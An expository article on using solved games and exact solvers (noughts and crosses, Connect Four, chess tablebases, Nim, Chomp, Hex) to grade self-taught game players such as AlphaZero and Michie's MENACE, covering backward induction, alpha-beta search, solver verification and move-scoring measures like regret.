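# Solved games as ground truth for testing self-taught players, and the limits of the method in larger games

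## Solved games and players that teach themselves

A game is solved when someone has proved what the result will be if both sides play perfectly. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. For many small games, and for parts of larger ones such as chess endings with few pieces left, the proof also covers individual positions, so a computer can look up which moves are right and which throw away a win or a draw. Researchers use these known correct answers as ground truth for testing programs that learn to play, because they can check each move a program makes.

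Ground truth is most needed for programs that learn without a teacher. If a program learned by imitating expert games, the evaluator can at least count how often it agrees with the experts. The evaluator has no such measure for a program that learned only by playing, and usually matches it against its own earlier versions instead. A win shows only that the newer version scores better against the older one. Both could be weak, and they could share a blind spot that no game between them would expose.

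### Game value and the three levels of solution

The games in question have two players with opposed interests, no dice and no hidden cards. Theorists call them zero-sum games of perfect information. If such a game must end, every position in it has a game value: the win, draw or loss that best play by both sides gives from there. The definition works backwards. A finished game has the value that the rules assign to it, and any other position is worth as much as the best position the player can move to. With +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the side of the player about to move,

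V(s) = the largest value of −V(s′), over all positions s′ that one move can reach from s.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, so no move can raise the value of a position for the player who makes it. A move that keeps the value the same is outcome-preserving, and perfect play consists only of such moves. A move that lowers the value is a mistake, regardless of who the opponent is. A player's prospects therefore improve only when the opponent makes a mistake.

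*Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) distinguishes three meanings of "solved". An ultra-weak solution proves only what the outcome is from the starting position if both sides play perfectly. The standard example is Hex, in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy and win too. Both players can't win, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player. This proof doesn't identify a winning move. An evaluator can use it to check a program's forecast for the empty board, and to conclude that a program that moved first and lost made a mistake, but not to find the mistake.

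A weak solution includes a strategy for each side that secures at least the game's value from the starting position. Checkers has had one since 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved the game a draw. The strategy is a useful test opponent because a learner that loses to it in a drawn game has certainly made a mistake, though a learner that draws may have made one too. Allis points out that a player with a weak solution of noughts and crosses only has to draw every game, and may pass up a win when the opponent allows one. The proof also may not cover positions that the strategy never reaches.

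An evaluator can mark any move in any match only if the game has a strong solution, meaning a strategy that secures the game value from every legal position. Noughts and crosses has been solved in this way.

For a game to count as weakly or strongly solved, Allis requires the solution to run on reasonable resources, roughly a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Otherwise chess would already count as solved, because searching every possible continuation would solve it in principle. Testing requires faster answers, because someone who wants to mark a hundred thousand moves needs an exact solver (a program or table that returns the true value of a position) that responds in much less than a minute.

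### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, is the best-known example of learning without a teacher. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games, and it learned by self-play, that is, by playing against itself.

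AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value estimate. The policy, p, gives a probability for each move. The value estimate, v, is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible continuations before it moves, a process called tree search, instead of simply playing the policy's most probable move. During training, its version, Monte Carlo tree search, simulated 800 lines of play for each move. Each line favours moves that have a high probability under the policy, have led to high value estimates so far, and have seldom been tried in earlier lines. The share of visits each move receives gives a second set of move probabilities, π, which takes the look-ahead into account.

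When a game ends with result z, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the forecast towards the game's actual result, the second pulls the policy towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the search in the next games. For chess, this loop ran through 44 million games in nine hours.

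Self-play training does not compare moves with correct play. The value estimate reflects how games between two fallible copies of the player tend to end, which may differ from the result under best play. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, checked its progress only against its own earlier versions. A new version began generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of its games against the best earlier version. AlphaZero dropped that test and kept updating a single network.

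### Elo ratings

To put many versions of a program on one scale, researchers use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is approximately

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

FIDE, the international chess federation, gives this formula as a close approximation to its official tables. A lead of 200 points makes the power of ten about 0.316, and the expected score comes out at 0.76. (The base matters. Silver and colleagues print the formula with the natural exponential and the same constant of 1/400, and taken literally that would turn a 200-point lead into 0.62.)

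The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a champion program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. This is good evidence that AlphaZero was the stronger player at one minute per move. But because chess has not been solved, nobody could count how many of AlphaZero's moves threw away a win in the 72 draws.

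Ratings measure players only relative to one another, so no rating corresponds to perfect play. FIDE (2023) describes its scale as "an arbitrary one", and adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any predicted result. Silver and colleagues used the published ratings of the opposing programs to set their scale, then rated successive versions of AlphaZero against them using a tournament played at one second per move.

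### Michie's matchbox machine

The evaluator's problem is older than neural networks, and a machine made of matchboxes illustrates it clearly. Its inventor, Donald Michie, had been a wartime codebreaker and then a geneticist. *Biology in machine intelligence* (Valsala Narayanan, 2026) recounts that he later founded a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh. Around 1960–61 he had little access to a computer, so he built a device that learned noughts and crosses by trial and error. He named it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine.

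The machine always moved first. Each box stood for one position it could face, with rotations and reflections merged. The main account, Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), gives 287 boxes. In *Machine Learning Explained*, the roboticist Brooks reports that he got 304 when he programmed a simulation: 1 for the first move, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth. He adds that Michie wrote 288 in a 1986 paper, but does not explain the difference. Matthew Scroggs's *MENACE* (2015) also gives 304, and Martin Gardner's *How to build a game-learning machine* (1962) gives 300, presumably a round figure.

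Each box held coloured beads, one colour for each available square. To move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it, tilted it, and played the colour that rolled to the front. At the start, the first-move box held four beads of each colour, the second-move boxes three, the third-move boxes two and the fourth-move boxes one. After a loss, the operator removed the chosen bead from every box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the chosen colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three. Because late boxes held fewer beads, a single result changed late moves much more than early ones. At the starting counts, a loss removed a quarter of the beads for the chosen opening move and possibly the only bead for the last one. Michie wanted this because he thought the latest move was usually most to blame.

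Michie judged the machine's progress by a line on a chart. The line dropped one level for each defeat and rose one for each draw and three for each win, and its slope measured the machine's "prowess" at any stage. Michie played 220 games against it over two days. By Gardner's account, the machine soon opened only in the corner and was drawing consistently after the twentieth game. Michie then tried unsound variations to trap it. These worked until the machine learned to cope with them, and he withdrew after losing eight games out of ten. Gardner concluded that the machine had become "a master player".

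Noughts and crosses is a draw with perfect play, so Michie must have made at least one mistake in each of the eight games he lost. The steep part of the line therefore reflects his gambling as well as the machine's skill. When the machine switched to corner openings, it had learned which opening worked best against Michie. All nine opening moves keep the draw, so the switch is not evidence of better play.

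Brooks could not reproduce results as good as Michie's and suspects that Michie chose his training games with care. Brooks's simulation shows how much the choice of opponent matters. He trained the machine from scratch for 4,000 games against each of three programs: one that played at random, one that played perfectly, and one that played perfectly except for a random move a quarter of the time. He then turned learning off and tested each trained machine against all three programs. The entries are the machine's percentages of wins, draws and losses.

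| Trained against | Tested against random play | Tested against perfect play | Tested against 25% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Random play | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Perfect play | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| 25% random moves | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

The machine trained on random play looks much improved when tested against a random opponent, but barely better than an untrained one when tested against a perfect opponent. The third row is more troubling for an evaluator, because that machine drew every test game against a perfect player but still lost 14% of its games to a random one. This is probably because a perfect opponent keeps play within a small part of the game, while a random one reaches positions whose boxes hardly changed during training. In each of those losses,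 the machine made at least one move that gave away a draw, and a match against the perfect player, however long, would not have revealed these mistakes.

Oliver Child, who built a replica and a computer version of the machine, describes the same problem in the learner's play in the Chalkdust article *Menace*. After training against random play, the machine sometimes made irrational moves, because its opponent had failed to block and the beads for bad moves had multiplied. Against perfect play, it lost so often that some boxes ran empty, including the box for the opening move, even though no opening move is a mistake.

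Michie also had the machine simulated on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played both sides at about a game a second, an early form of self-play. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. When only one side learned, against an opponent that moved at random, it did not become infallible in either of two runs. Michie blamed rewards so strong that the program came to favor or avoid moves on too little evidence. He then changed the program to grade each result against the average of its past results, so that a draw counted as good for a player that usually lost and bad for one that usually won. This is sensible for learning, but evaluation needs a grading standard that stays fixed while the player changes.

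In a lost game that Brooks describes, the machine opens in the middle of the top row and the opponent takes the top right corner. The machine replies in the middle of the bottom row. The opponent takes the centre, which threatens a diagonal, and the machine has to block at the bottom left. The opponent then takes the bottom right corner and has two lines to complete, of which the machine can block only one. Michie's rule removes a bead from all four boxes, although the solution of the game shows that only the machine's second move was a mistake. The opening kept a draw possible, and taking the centre next would have done so too. The game was already lost by the third move, so the last two moves did not change the result.

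Against a random opponent, the same second move might well have led to a win and three extra beads. But the move to the bottom row still turns a drawn position into a lost one, whether or not the opponent takes advantage. A solved game therefore supplements a chart of results or a rating with a fixed standard that does not depend on the opponent.

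## How the correct answers are computed

A program can solve a game using the recursion that defines game value, in which V(s) is the largest of the values −V(s′). It starts from the finished games, works out the values of the positions one move earlier, and continues back to the starting position. Game theorists call this backward induction.

An ending in noughts and crosses is small enough to work out by hand. With the cells numbered 1 to 9 by rows, X holds 1, 2 and 6, O holds 3, 5 and 9, and X is to move. The numbers below mark the empty cells.

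| X | X | O |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O | X |
| 7 | 8 | O |

O threatens to complete the diagonal 3-5-7. If X takes cell 7, O can reply at 4 or 8. After a reply at 4, X fills cell 8 and the game is a draw. After a reply at 8, X takes cell 4 and wins with the left-hand column. O prefers the draw, so the position after X takes cell 7 is worth 0. If X takes cell 4 or cell 8 instead, O wins at once by taking 7, so both positions are worth +1 to O and −1 to X. X's position is therefore worth the largest of 0, −1 and −1, which is 0, and X can secure the draw only by taking cell 7.

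The same procedure solves the whole game. Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, counted 255,168 different games but only 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as one. Games outnumber positions because different move orders can lead to the same board. In the ending above, X7-O4-X8 and X8-O4-X7 produce the same final board. A program that stores the value of each position has to compute that value only once.

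An evaluator needs more of these values than a player does. Lomont proved that a table of 22 positions is enough for a program to never lose when it moves first, because its own choice of moves limits which positions it can reach. With 74 more entries, it can also move second without losing. But a learner being tested will reach positions that such a table leaves out.

### Alpha-beta search

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high and try to line up four. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions, so a solver that has to answer within a second must skip nearly all of them. Alpha-beta search does this without risking a wrong answer. Suppose that in the ending above, it first tries cell 7 for X and finds a draw. It then tries cell 4 and finds that O can win by replying at 7. The search can skip O's other reply because X already has a better option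 than cell 4.

Alpha-beta search is named after the two bounds it tracks. Alpha is the result the player to move can already secure, and beta is the most the opponent will allow, given the opponent's alternatives earlier in the line. Once the search finds a move worth beta or more, it stops examining the position, because the opponent would have avoided it.

How much work alpha-beta search saves depends on the order in which it tries moves. If every position offers b moves and the game lasts h moves, there are b^h endings to examine. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2025) gives b^(h/2) as a lower limit for any exact method, and alpha-beta comes close to it only if it tries good moves first. With seven moves per position and ten moves to go, b^h is about 282 million and b^(h/2) is about 17,000. Connect Four solvers therefore usually try the central columns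 first. They also keep a transposition table, a store of positions already searched, so that they don't repeat the work when another move order reaches the same board.

Skipping can leave some moves without exact values, which matters for grading. Suppose that, after X takes cell 8, the search looks first at O's reply at 4, which leads to a draw. Cell 8 can't be better than cell 7, so the search stops there without establishing that cell 8 loses. The value of the position is still correct, but the search gives only an upper bound for cell 8. To grade every move, an evaluator has to solve each resulting position separately. An open-source program, *connect-four-solver 0.2.4*, does this when a user asks for all the best moves.

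Pascal Pons wrote the Connect Four solver that several research groups use as their standard. Pons, in *Rules of the Game*, describes it as an alpha-beta solver that shows a score for each playable column, positive for a winning move and negative for a losing one. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, give the formula. If m discs are already on the board, a move that wins immediately scores

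(42 + 1 − m) / 2, rounded down,

and any other move scores minus the best score that the opponent can then obtain. A draw scores 0.

Each player has 21 discs, so a win with the last disc scores 1, a win with the second-to-last scores 2, and the fastest possible win, with the fourth disc, scores 18. Pons describes the size of the score as the number of moves before the end of the game, which must mean the point when the board is full, since faster wins score higher. With best play, the first player opens in the centre and wins with the 41st disc of the game, the latest the first player can win. Forty discs are on the board before that move, so the formula gives 1.5, which rounds down to 1.

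### Working backwards to build tables

A Connect Four board fills up, so every line of play ends. But chess pieces can move back and forth, so a position can recur and its value may depend on itself. Builders of endgame tablebases (tables of exact results for every position with a given small set of pieces) avoid this circularity by working backwards from checkmate, an idea Richard Bellman proposed in 1965.

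*Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* gives the exact rule for sorting positions into levels. Level 0 contains every position in which the losing side is checkmated. If it is the winner's turn, a position joins the next level when at least one move leads to the level just completed. If it is the loser's turn, the position joins only when every legal move leads to a position that already has a level. The program finds candidates by taking moves back from the latest level, so it doesn't have to scan the whole table each time. When no more positions join, the remaining positions are draws because neither side can force a win from them.

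In one example, White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is Black's move. The black king can go only to b8, where the queen mates it from b7, or to d8, where the queen mates it from d7. White wins in one move after either reply, so the position is lost for Black in two, counting each side's moves separately. If White's king is on b5 instead and it is White's move, the position is won for White in three, because the king can move to c6 and reach the first position.

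A capture or a pawn promotion changes which pieces are on the board, so the program needs finished tables for the endings that can follow. Builders therefore start with the fewest pieces and work up. Their tables now cover every chess ending with up to seven pieces, assuming neither side can still castle.

Working backwards can also solve a whole game if it is small enough. Böck (2025) did this for Connect Four in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*. The program first worked forwards to find every position that can arise for each number of discs played, then worked back from the full boards. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, drawn if it is not won but some move leads to a draw, and lost otherwise.

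Böck's program handled positions in sets instead of storing trillions of separate entries. Each set was represented by a binary decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no questions about the board that determines whether a position belongs to the set. The calculation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the finished table takes up 89.6 GB.

### Mathematical rules for Nim and Chomp

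For a few games, a short calculation replaces the search. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The nim-sum is the result of writing the heap sizes in binary and adding them without carrying, so that each column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. With best play, the player to move loses exactly when the nim-sum is zero.

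Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, use a board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 9, so the player to move can win. A winning move must leave an even number of ones in every column. Only the heap of nine has a one in the eights column, and the move must remove both of that heap's ones, which means taking all nine counters. Any of the other 24 of the 25 legal moves lets the opponent win.

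Backward induction shows why the rule works. The empty board has nim-sum zero, and the player to move there has lost. From any other position with nim-sum zero, a move changes exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. From a position with a non-zero nim-sum, the player can always make it zero by picking a heap with a one in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns. This move is legal because the leftmost changed digit goes from one to zero, which makes the heap smaller. A player who faces a non-zero nim-sum can therefore leave a nim-sum of zero after each of their moves until the board is empty.

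Grundy numbers extend this idea to every finite game in which both players have the same moves available and the player who cannot move loses. A position's Grundy number is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that none of the positions one move away has. Mathematicians write it as

g(s) = mex{ g(s′) : s′ one move from s },

where mex stands for "minimum excluded value". Zero again marks a loss for the player to move. In Nim, the Grundy number equals the nim-sum.

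Chomp starts from a rectangle of squares. Each player in turn removes a square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top left square loses. The poisoned square alone has Grundy number 0. Two squares, side by side or one above the other, lead only to that position, so their Grundy number is 1. An L-shape of three squares leads only to positions with 1, so its number is 0 and the player to move loses. A full two-by-two board leads to positions with 0, 1 and 1, so its number is 2, and the winning move is to take the bottom right square and leave the L.

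Chomp has no known general shortcut like the nim-sum, so Kong and colleagues' solver works through the possible positions and stores the Grundy number of each. The larger of their main test boards, ten by eleven, has only about 350,000 positions, but the number grows exponentially with board size.

### Artificial games with known values

A researcher can also choose the answers first and build a game around them. Earlier artificial games usually worked the other way. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) recounts that Judea Pearl's 1980 model set wins and losses at the ends of the tree and derived the values of earlier positions from them. Boige and colleagues point out that when these results are independent of one another, the starting position of a very deep tree almost always has the same value. The model also doesn't reproduce the way a good position in a real game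 tends to lead to other good positions.

The "forward model" begins with a value x for the starting position. The program picks one of the next positions at random and gives it the value −x for the opponent, who moves next, so at least one move keeps the value x. It gives the other next positions random values no lower than −x, so no move can do better than x. It then repeats the step for each new position. From a lost position (x = −1), every move leads to a win for the opponent. From a drawn position (x = 0), at least one move keeps the draw, and each of the others either draws or loses.

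*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) tests learners on such trees. Each tree is a win for the first player, and lines end early with a probability of 5% at each position. The three kinds of game last up to 20 moves with two choices per move, up to 10 with five choices, and up to 5 with twenty. Results chosen at random were equally likely to be wins, draws or losses. With twenty choices, a little over seven moves in a won position therefore keep the win, on average, so a learner choosing at random would be right about 37% of the time.

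These game trees need no solver, and the researcher can adjust their difficulty. But they have no board, and only the sequence of moves identifies a position, so a learner has little chance to apply what it learned in one position to another. They are useful for studying how a learner explores, but they don't represent well the games in which similar-looking positions call for similar moves.

### Solvers with and without distance

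Some solvers return only win, draw or loss, and others also return the distance to the end of the game. For Connect Four, Boige and colleagues used Pons's solver, which gives the distance and answered every position in less than a second. For Hex on a seven-by-seven board, they used MoHex, which gives only the result and took up to a minute for most positions. MoHex relies heavily on virtual connections, groups of stones that their owner can link even if the opponent moves first, so it can often determine the winner long before the board fills up.

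They call the first kind a "strong" oracle and the second a "weak" one. These labels are unrelated to Allis's strong and weak solutions. MoHex is exact in any position it solves. Böck's table covers every position in Connect Four but contains no distances, so Böck added an alpha-beta search to find the fastest win or slowest loss.

Without distances to the end of the game, a solver treats all moves in a lost position as equally good, and an evaluator can't distinguish a defence that prolongs the game from one that loses quickly. The solver is also an easier opponent, because it picks moves arbitrarily once it is losing. In chess, a player that used only the fact that a move was winning to choose it could keep repeating positions and never deliver mate.

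Chess tables can record depth to mate, which is the number of moves to checkmate, or depth to zeroing, which is the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move. Depth to zeroing is used because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Some positions that would otherwise be wins are draws under this rule, so an evaluator has to decide whether the correct answers should take it into account. A program that mistakes depth to zeroing for depth to mate will also play bad moves. Hurd and Haworth show in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that it will refuse to capture an undefended piece.

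### Checking the solvers

A solver can have bugs, and playing games with it is a weak way to find them. Lomont's table-driven player lost none of 200,000 games against a random opponent. That is some evidence that it doesn't make losing moves, but it would not reveal a move that turned a win into a draw.

A better check compares each stored value with the values one move later. In a game that must end, the whole table is correct if the final positions are right and every other value follows from the values one move later. This check is not enough for chess tables that don't store distances. Two positions that lead only to each other could both be labelled "White wins" and pass the check, even though White would never win. Storing distances fixes this, because a position won in seven must lead to one lost in six, and distances can't keep decreasing around a cycle.

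A program that checks a table can contain the same errors as the program that generated it. Eugene Nalimov, whose chess tables became a standard, tested each table for consistency after building it, but Hurd and Haworth report that the test shared 80% of its code with the generator. They also describe a generator that failed to record some positions that were already checkmate. Because larger tables take values from smaller ones, the error spread to seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece tables before anyone noticed. A test confined to a single table would miss errors in the values taken from smaller tables.

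Independent recomputation is stronger evidence. Schaeffer's team compared its checkers tables with those of a separate project and found errors in both. The team also traced faults to compilers, processors, memory and disks. For Connect Four, Böck's position counts match those published by John Tromp, who wrote an earlier solver, and the new table agrees with another group's partial solution.

The most demanding check is a formal proof. Hurd translated the rules of chess, without pawns or castling, into about 60 logical definitions. He then proved that tables for endings with up to four pieces follow from those definitions, using a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the last. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* describes a similar proof for a general-purpose generator, which its author tried out on an old Roman game of three hunters against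 a bear. The author doubts that the current program could handle chess endings with more than four pieces. People still have to check that the definitions match the real rules.

Even a correct table can give wrong answers if the program that reads it has a bug. Such a bug made the checkers program KingsRow lose a game that should have been a draw at a world computer championship, and the loss put it out of contention for the title.

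## How moves, value estimates and whole games are scored

An evaluator with a reliable solver can mark every move of a game, but the number of mistakes depends on what counts as one. Kong and colleagues give Pons's score for each move of a Connect Four game that AlphaZero played against itself. The game lasted 39 moves and the first player won, which is also the result of best play, but five of the moves gave away a win or a draw.

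The first player opened in the sixth column, which turned a win into a loss, because only the central column wins. The second player's tenth move turned a win into a draw, and the first player's eleventh turned a draw into a loss. The second player made two more mistakes, turning a win into a draw on the fourteenth move and a draw into a loss on the twenty-second. Three other moves differed from the solver's choice but did not change the result under best play. The second player chose a slower win than necessary on the fourth move, and the first player, already losing, chose moves that lost sooner than necessary on the third and ninth.

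Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, would not count those three moves as mistakes. They graded Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, on endings with three and four pieces. By their definition, a mistake turns a draw into a loss or a win into anything less, so every outcome-preserving move is correct, however slow. Kong and colleagues count a move as correct only if it is one of the solver's best. Pons's scores reward fast wins and slow losses, so all three moves count as errors. The scores for the game, with both players' moves combined, are:

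| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moves among the solver's best | 31 of 39 | 79% |
| Outcome-preserving moves | 34 of 39 | 87% |
| Outcome-preserving moves, without positions already lost | 21 of 26 | 81% |
| Average regret (win 1, draw 0, loss −1) | 6 / 39 | 0.15 |
| Moves that turned a win into a loss | 1 of 39 | 3% |

In a game that must end, a player that makes only outcome-preserving moves always gets at least the game value, so speed doesn't affect the result. But in chess, a player can keep a won position without ever delivering mate, a case that Haque and colleagues leave for future work. Matching the solver's best moves is a stricter test and lets an evaluator grade the defence of a lost position, but it penalises a move that wins slightly more slowly as much as one that throws the win away.

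Kong and colleagues also report when the first error occurred and the longest run of moves without one. In this game, the first error was the opening move, and the longest error-free run was the last 17 moves. That run is weaker evidence of skill than its length suggests, because the columns were filling up by then and the players had fewer moves to choose from.

### Regret and blunders

Regret measures how much a move costs. If a player moves from position s to position s′, the regret is

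V(s) + V(s′).

The values are added because V(s′) is from the opponent's side. A move that keeps a win has a regret of 1 − 1 = 0. Turning a win into a draw, or a draw into a loss, has a regret of 1, and turning a win into a loss has a regret of 2. The five mistakes in the Connect Four game therefore have a total regret of 6. Hex has no draws, so every mistake has a regret of 2, and average regret is twice the share of moves that are mistakes.

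Boige and colleagues use a more general formula that multiplies future values by a discount factor, γ. With γ = 1, the speed of a win makes no difference. With γ = 0.99, winning immediately is worth 1 and winning on the player's next turn is worth 0.98, so the slower win is worth 0.02 less. An evaluator can then penalise slow wins less than real mistakes.

For Connect Four, Boige and colleagues also report a blunder rate, which counts only moves that turn a win directly into a loss. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines a blunder more broadly, as any move that lowers the game value. Haque and colleagues call such a move a mistake. Blunder rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

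An evaluator also has to specify how the player chooses its moves. Suppose O has to answer a corner opening in noughts and crosses, and the policy gives a probability of 60% to the centre, the only reply that draws. A program that always plays the most probable move has no regret here, while one that samples its move from the policy has an expected regret of 0.4. Tree search changes the choice again, so Haque and colleagues score the raw policy separately from the full program, and test the full program at several search budgets. They ran the search on a single processor thread because using several would make its choices vary from run to run.

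### Value estimates

Boige and colleagues score value estimates by their mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the forecast and the true value across the test positions. This is a fair measure of the forecasts but a poor guide to the moves a program will choose with them. Three imaginary value estimators for O's reply to a corner opening illustrate this, with all values given from O's side.

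| O's reply | True value | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| One particular edge | −1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Each of the other six squares | −1 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| **Reply chosen** | | Centre | Edge | Any |
| **Expected regret** | | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |

Estimator A has by far the largest error but always picks the right move. It overrates every reply by 0.4, so the replies stay in the correct order, and only the order matters when choosing a move. Estimator B values seven of the eight replies exactly but overrates a losing one just enough to play it. Estimator C predicts a loss for every reply. It has the smallest error of the three because most replies do lose, but it rates them all the same and has to choose at random. An evaluator should therefore compare a program's error with that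 of the best constant guess on the same positions.

Boige and colleagues measure regret as well as value error because an agent whose estimates are all off by the same amount still picks the best move. Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021), in *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*, similarly point out that an agent may never learn to predict values correctly and yet always take the best action. The errors can also differ from move to move. Wins, draws and losses are at least 1 apart in value, so an outcome-preserving move will always rank above a mistake if every estimate is off by less than 0.5.

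The argument about constant bias applies to a program that looks one move ahead. Even then, a bias greater than 1 could make the program choose a drawn continuation over an immediate win, because it scores moves that end the game exactly, without the bias. In a deeper search, estimates that are too high for whichever player is about to move favour one side after an odd number of moves and the other side after an even number. Monte Carlo tree search averages estimates from different depths, so the bias may not cancel when the program compares moves.

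### What a random player would score

A player's percentage of correct moves is hard to interpret without knowing what percentage it would get right by chance. O's first reply in noughts and crosses is a convenient example because rotations and reflections reduce X's nine openings to three.

| X's opening | Replies that keep the draw | Score of random play |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1 of 8: the centre | 12.5% |
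| Centre | 4 of 8: the corners | 50% |
| Edge | 4 of 8: the centre, the two nearest corners and the opposite edge | 50% |

A random player scores an average of 37.5% over the three positions. If the evaluator adds the empty board, where all nine of X's moves keep the draw, the random player scores 100% on that position and its average rises to about 53%, although its play has not improved. The average also depends on how the evaluator weights the positions. If all nine openings are counted separately, the corner and edge openings count four times each and the centre once, and the average falls to 33% without the empty board and 40% with it.

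Lost positions inflate the score in the same way, because no move there can make the outcome worse. In the Connect Four game, 13 of the 39 moves came from lost positions, and leaving them out reduces the share of outcome-preserving moves from 87% to 81%. Moves from lost positions also lower average regret, since each has a regret of zero.

Anderson and colleagues excluded both kinds of position when they used chess tables to grade human players. They took positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million online games and a million tournament games. They defined a position's "blunder potential" as the number of mistakes available divided by the number of legal moves, which is the probability that a random move would be a mistake. In tic-tac-toe, O's blunder potential is 7/8 after a corner opening and 1/2 after a center or edge opening.

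They then compared real players with a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given correct move as any given mistake. If b of the n legal moves are mistakes, the model's probability of making one is

b / (c(n − b) + b).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the online players and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. In noughts and crosses, c = 15 would give an error rate of 32% after a corner opening and 6% after a centre or edge opening. A player's error rate therefore depends on the mix of positions as well as on skill. In the chess data, tournament players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often when 90% of the legal moves were mistakes than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were.

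One remedy is to correct the score for chance:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Suppose a learner averages 80% on O's three replies. Adding the empty board, where no move is wrong, raises its score to 85% but leaves the corrected score at 0.68. It is still simpler to leave out such positions, or report them separately, so that the percentage covers only real choices.

Haque and colleagues leave these positions out and report won and drawn positions separately. In queen-versus-rook endings, the raw policy of their stronger network erred in about 0.15% of won positions and 2% of drawn ones. Only 3.4% of the positions were draws, so a single overall error rate would have largely hidden the network's weakness in draws.

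In Chomp, Kong and colleagues score only positions with a winning move, so the number of moves they can score depends on the opponent. If the first player makes no mistakes, the second player never has a winning move, and none of the second player's moves can be scored. The chance of picking a winning move at random also differs greatly between their two games. On a nine-by-ten Chomp board, two of the 90 opening moves win, or about 2%. In Connect Four, one of seven opening moves wins, or 14%. Their Connect Four measure also penalises slow wins, while their Chomp measure does not, so the same percentage in the two games would not mean the same level of play.

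### Whole games against an exact solver

A player that scores well on single moves can still be far from perfect over whole games. If it makes an outcome-preserving move 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of playing 20 moves without a mistake is 0.98^20, or about 67%. To play 90% of such games without a mistake, it would need to preserve the outcome on about 99.5% of its moves.

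Mistakes are not independent, because some positions are harder than others and one error may lead to more difficult positions. In Kong and colleagues' tests on the nine-by-ten Chomp board, a version of AlphaZero that had also trained on the solver's answers chose a winning move in 94.8% of the positions that had one. With about 19 scored moves per game, if mistakes were independent, about 22 of 60 self-play games would have contained none. The actual number was 34, because the 58 mistakes were concentrated in the other 26 games. Single-move accuracy therefore doesn't determine how many games a player will complete without a mistake, so the evaluator has to count them.

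Boige and colleagues score whole games by playing the learner against an exact solver. The solver never makes a mistake that would let the learner recover, so a single move that lowers the value of the learner's position is enough to worsen the result.

Two players that always choose the same move in the same position would keep repeating the same game. The researchers therefore start games from fixed openings, 406 for Connect Four and 128 for Hex. Their error rate is the share of games in which the learner gets a worse result than the game value of the opening. A draw counts as an error only if the learner could have forced a win from the opening.

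By this definition, a learner can't make an error from a lost opening, because it can't do worse than lose. According to the solver, 64 of the Hex openings are won and 64 are lost. If the evaluator counts all 128 openings, an error rate of 20% means the learner failed to win 40% of the games it could have won.

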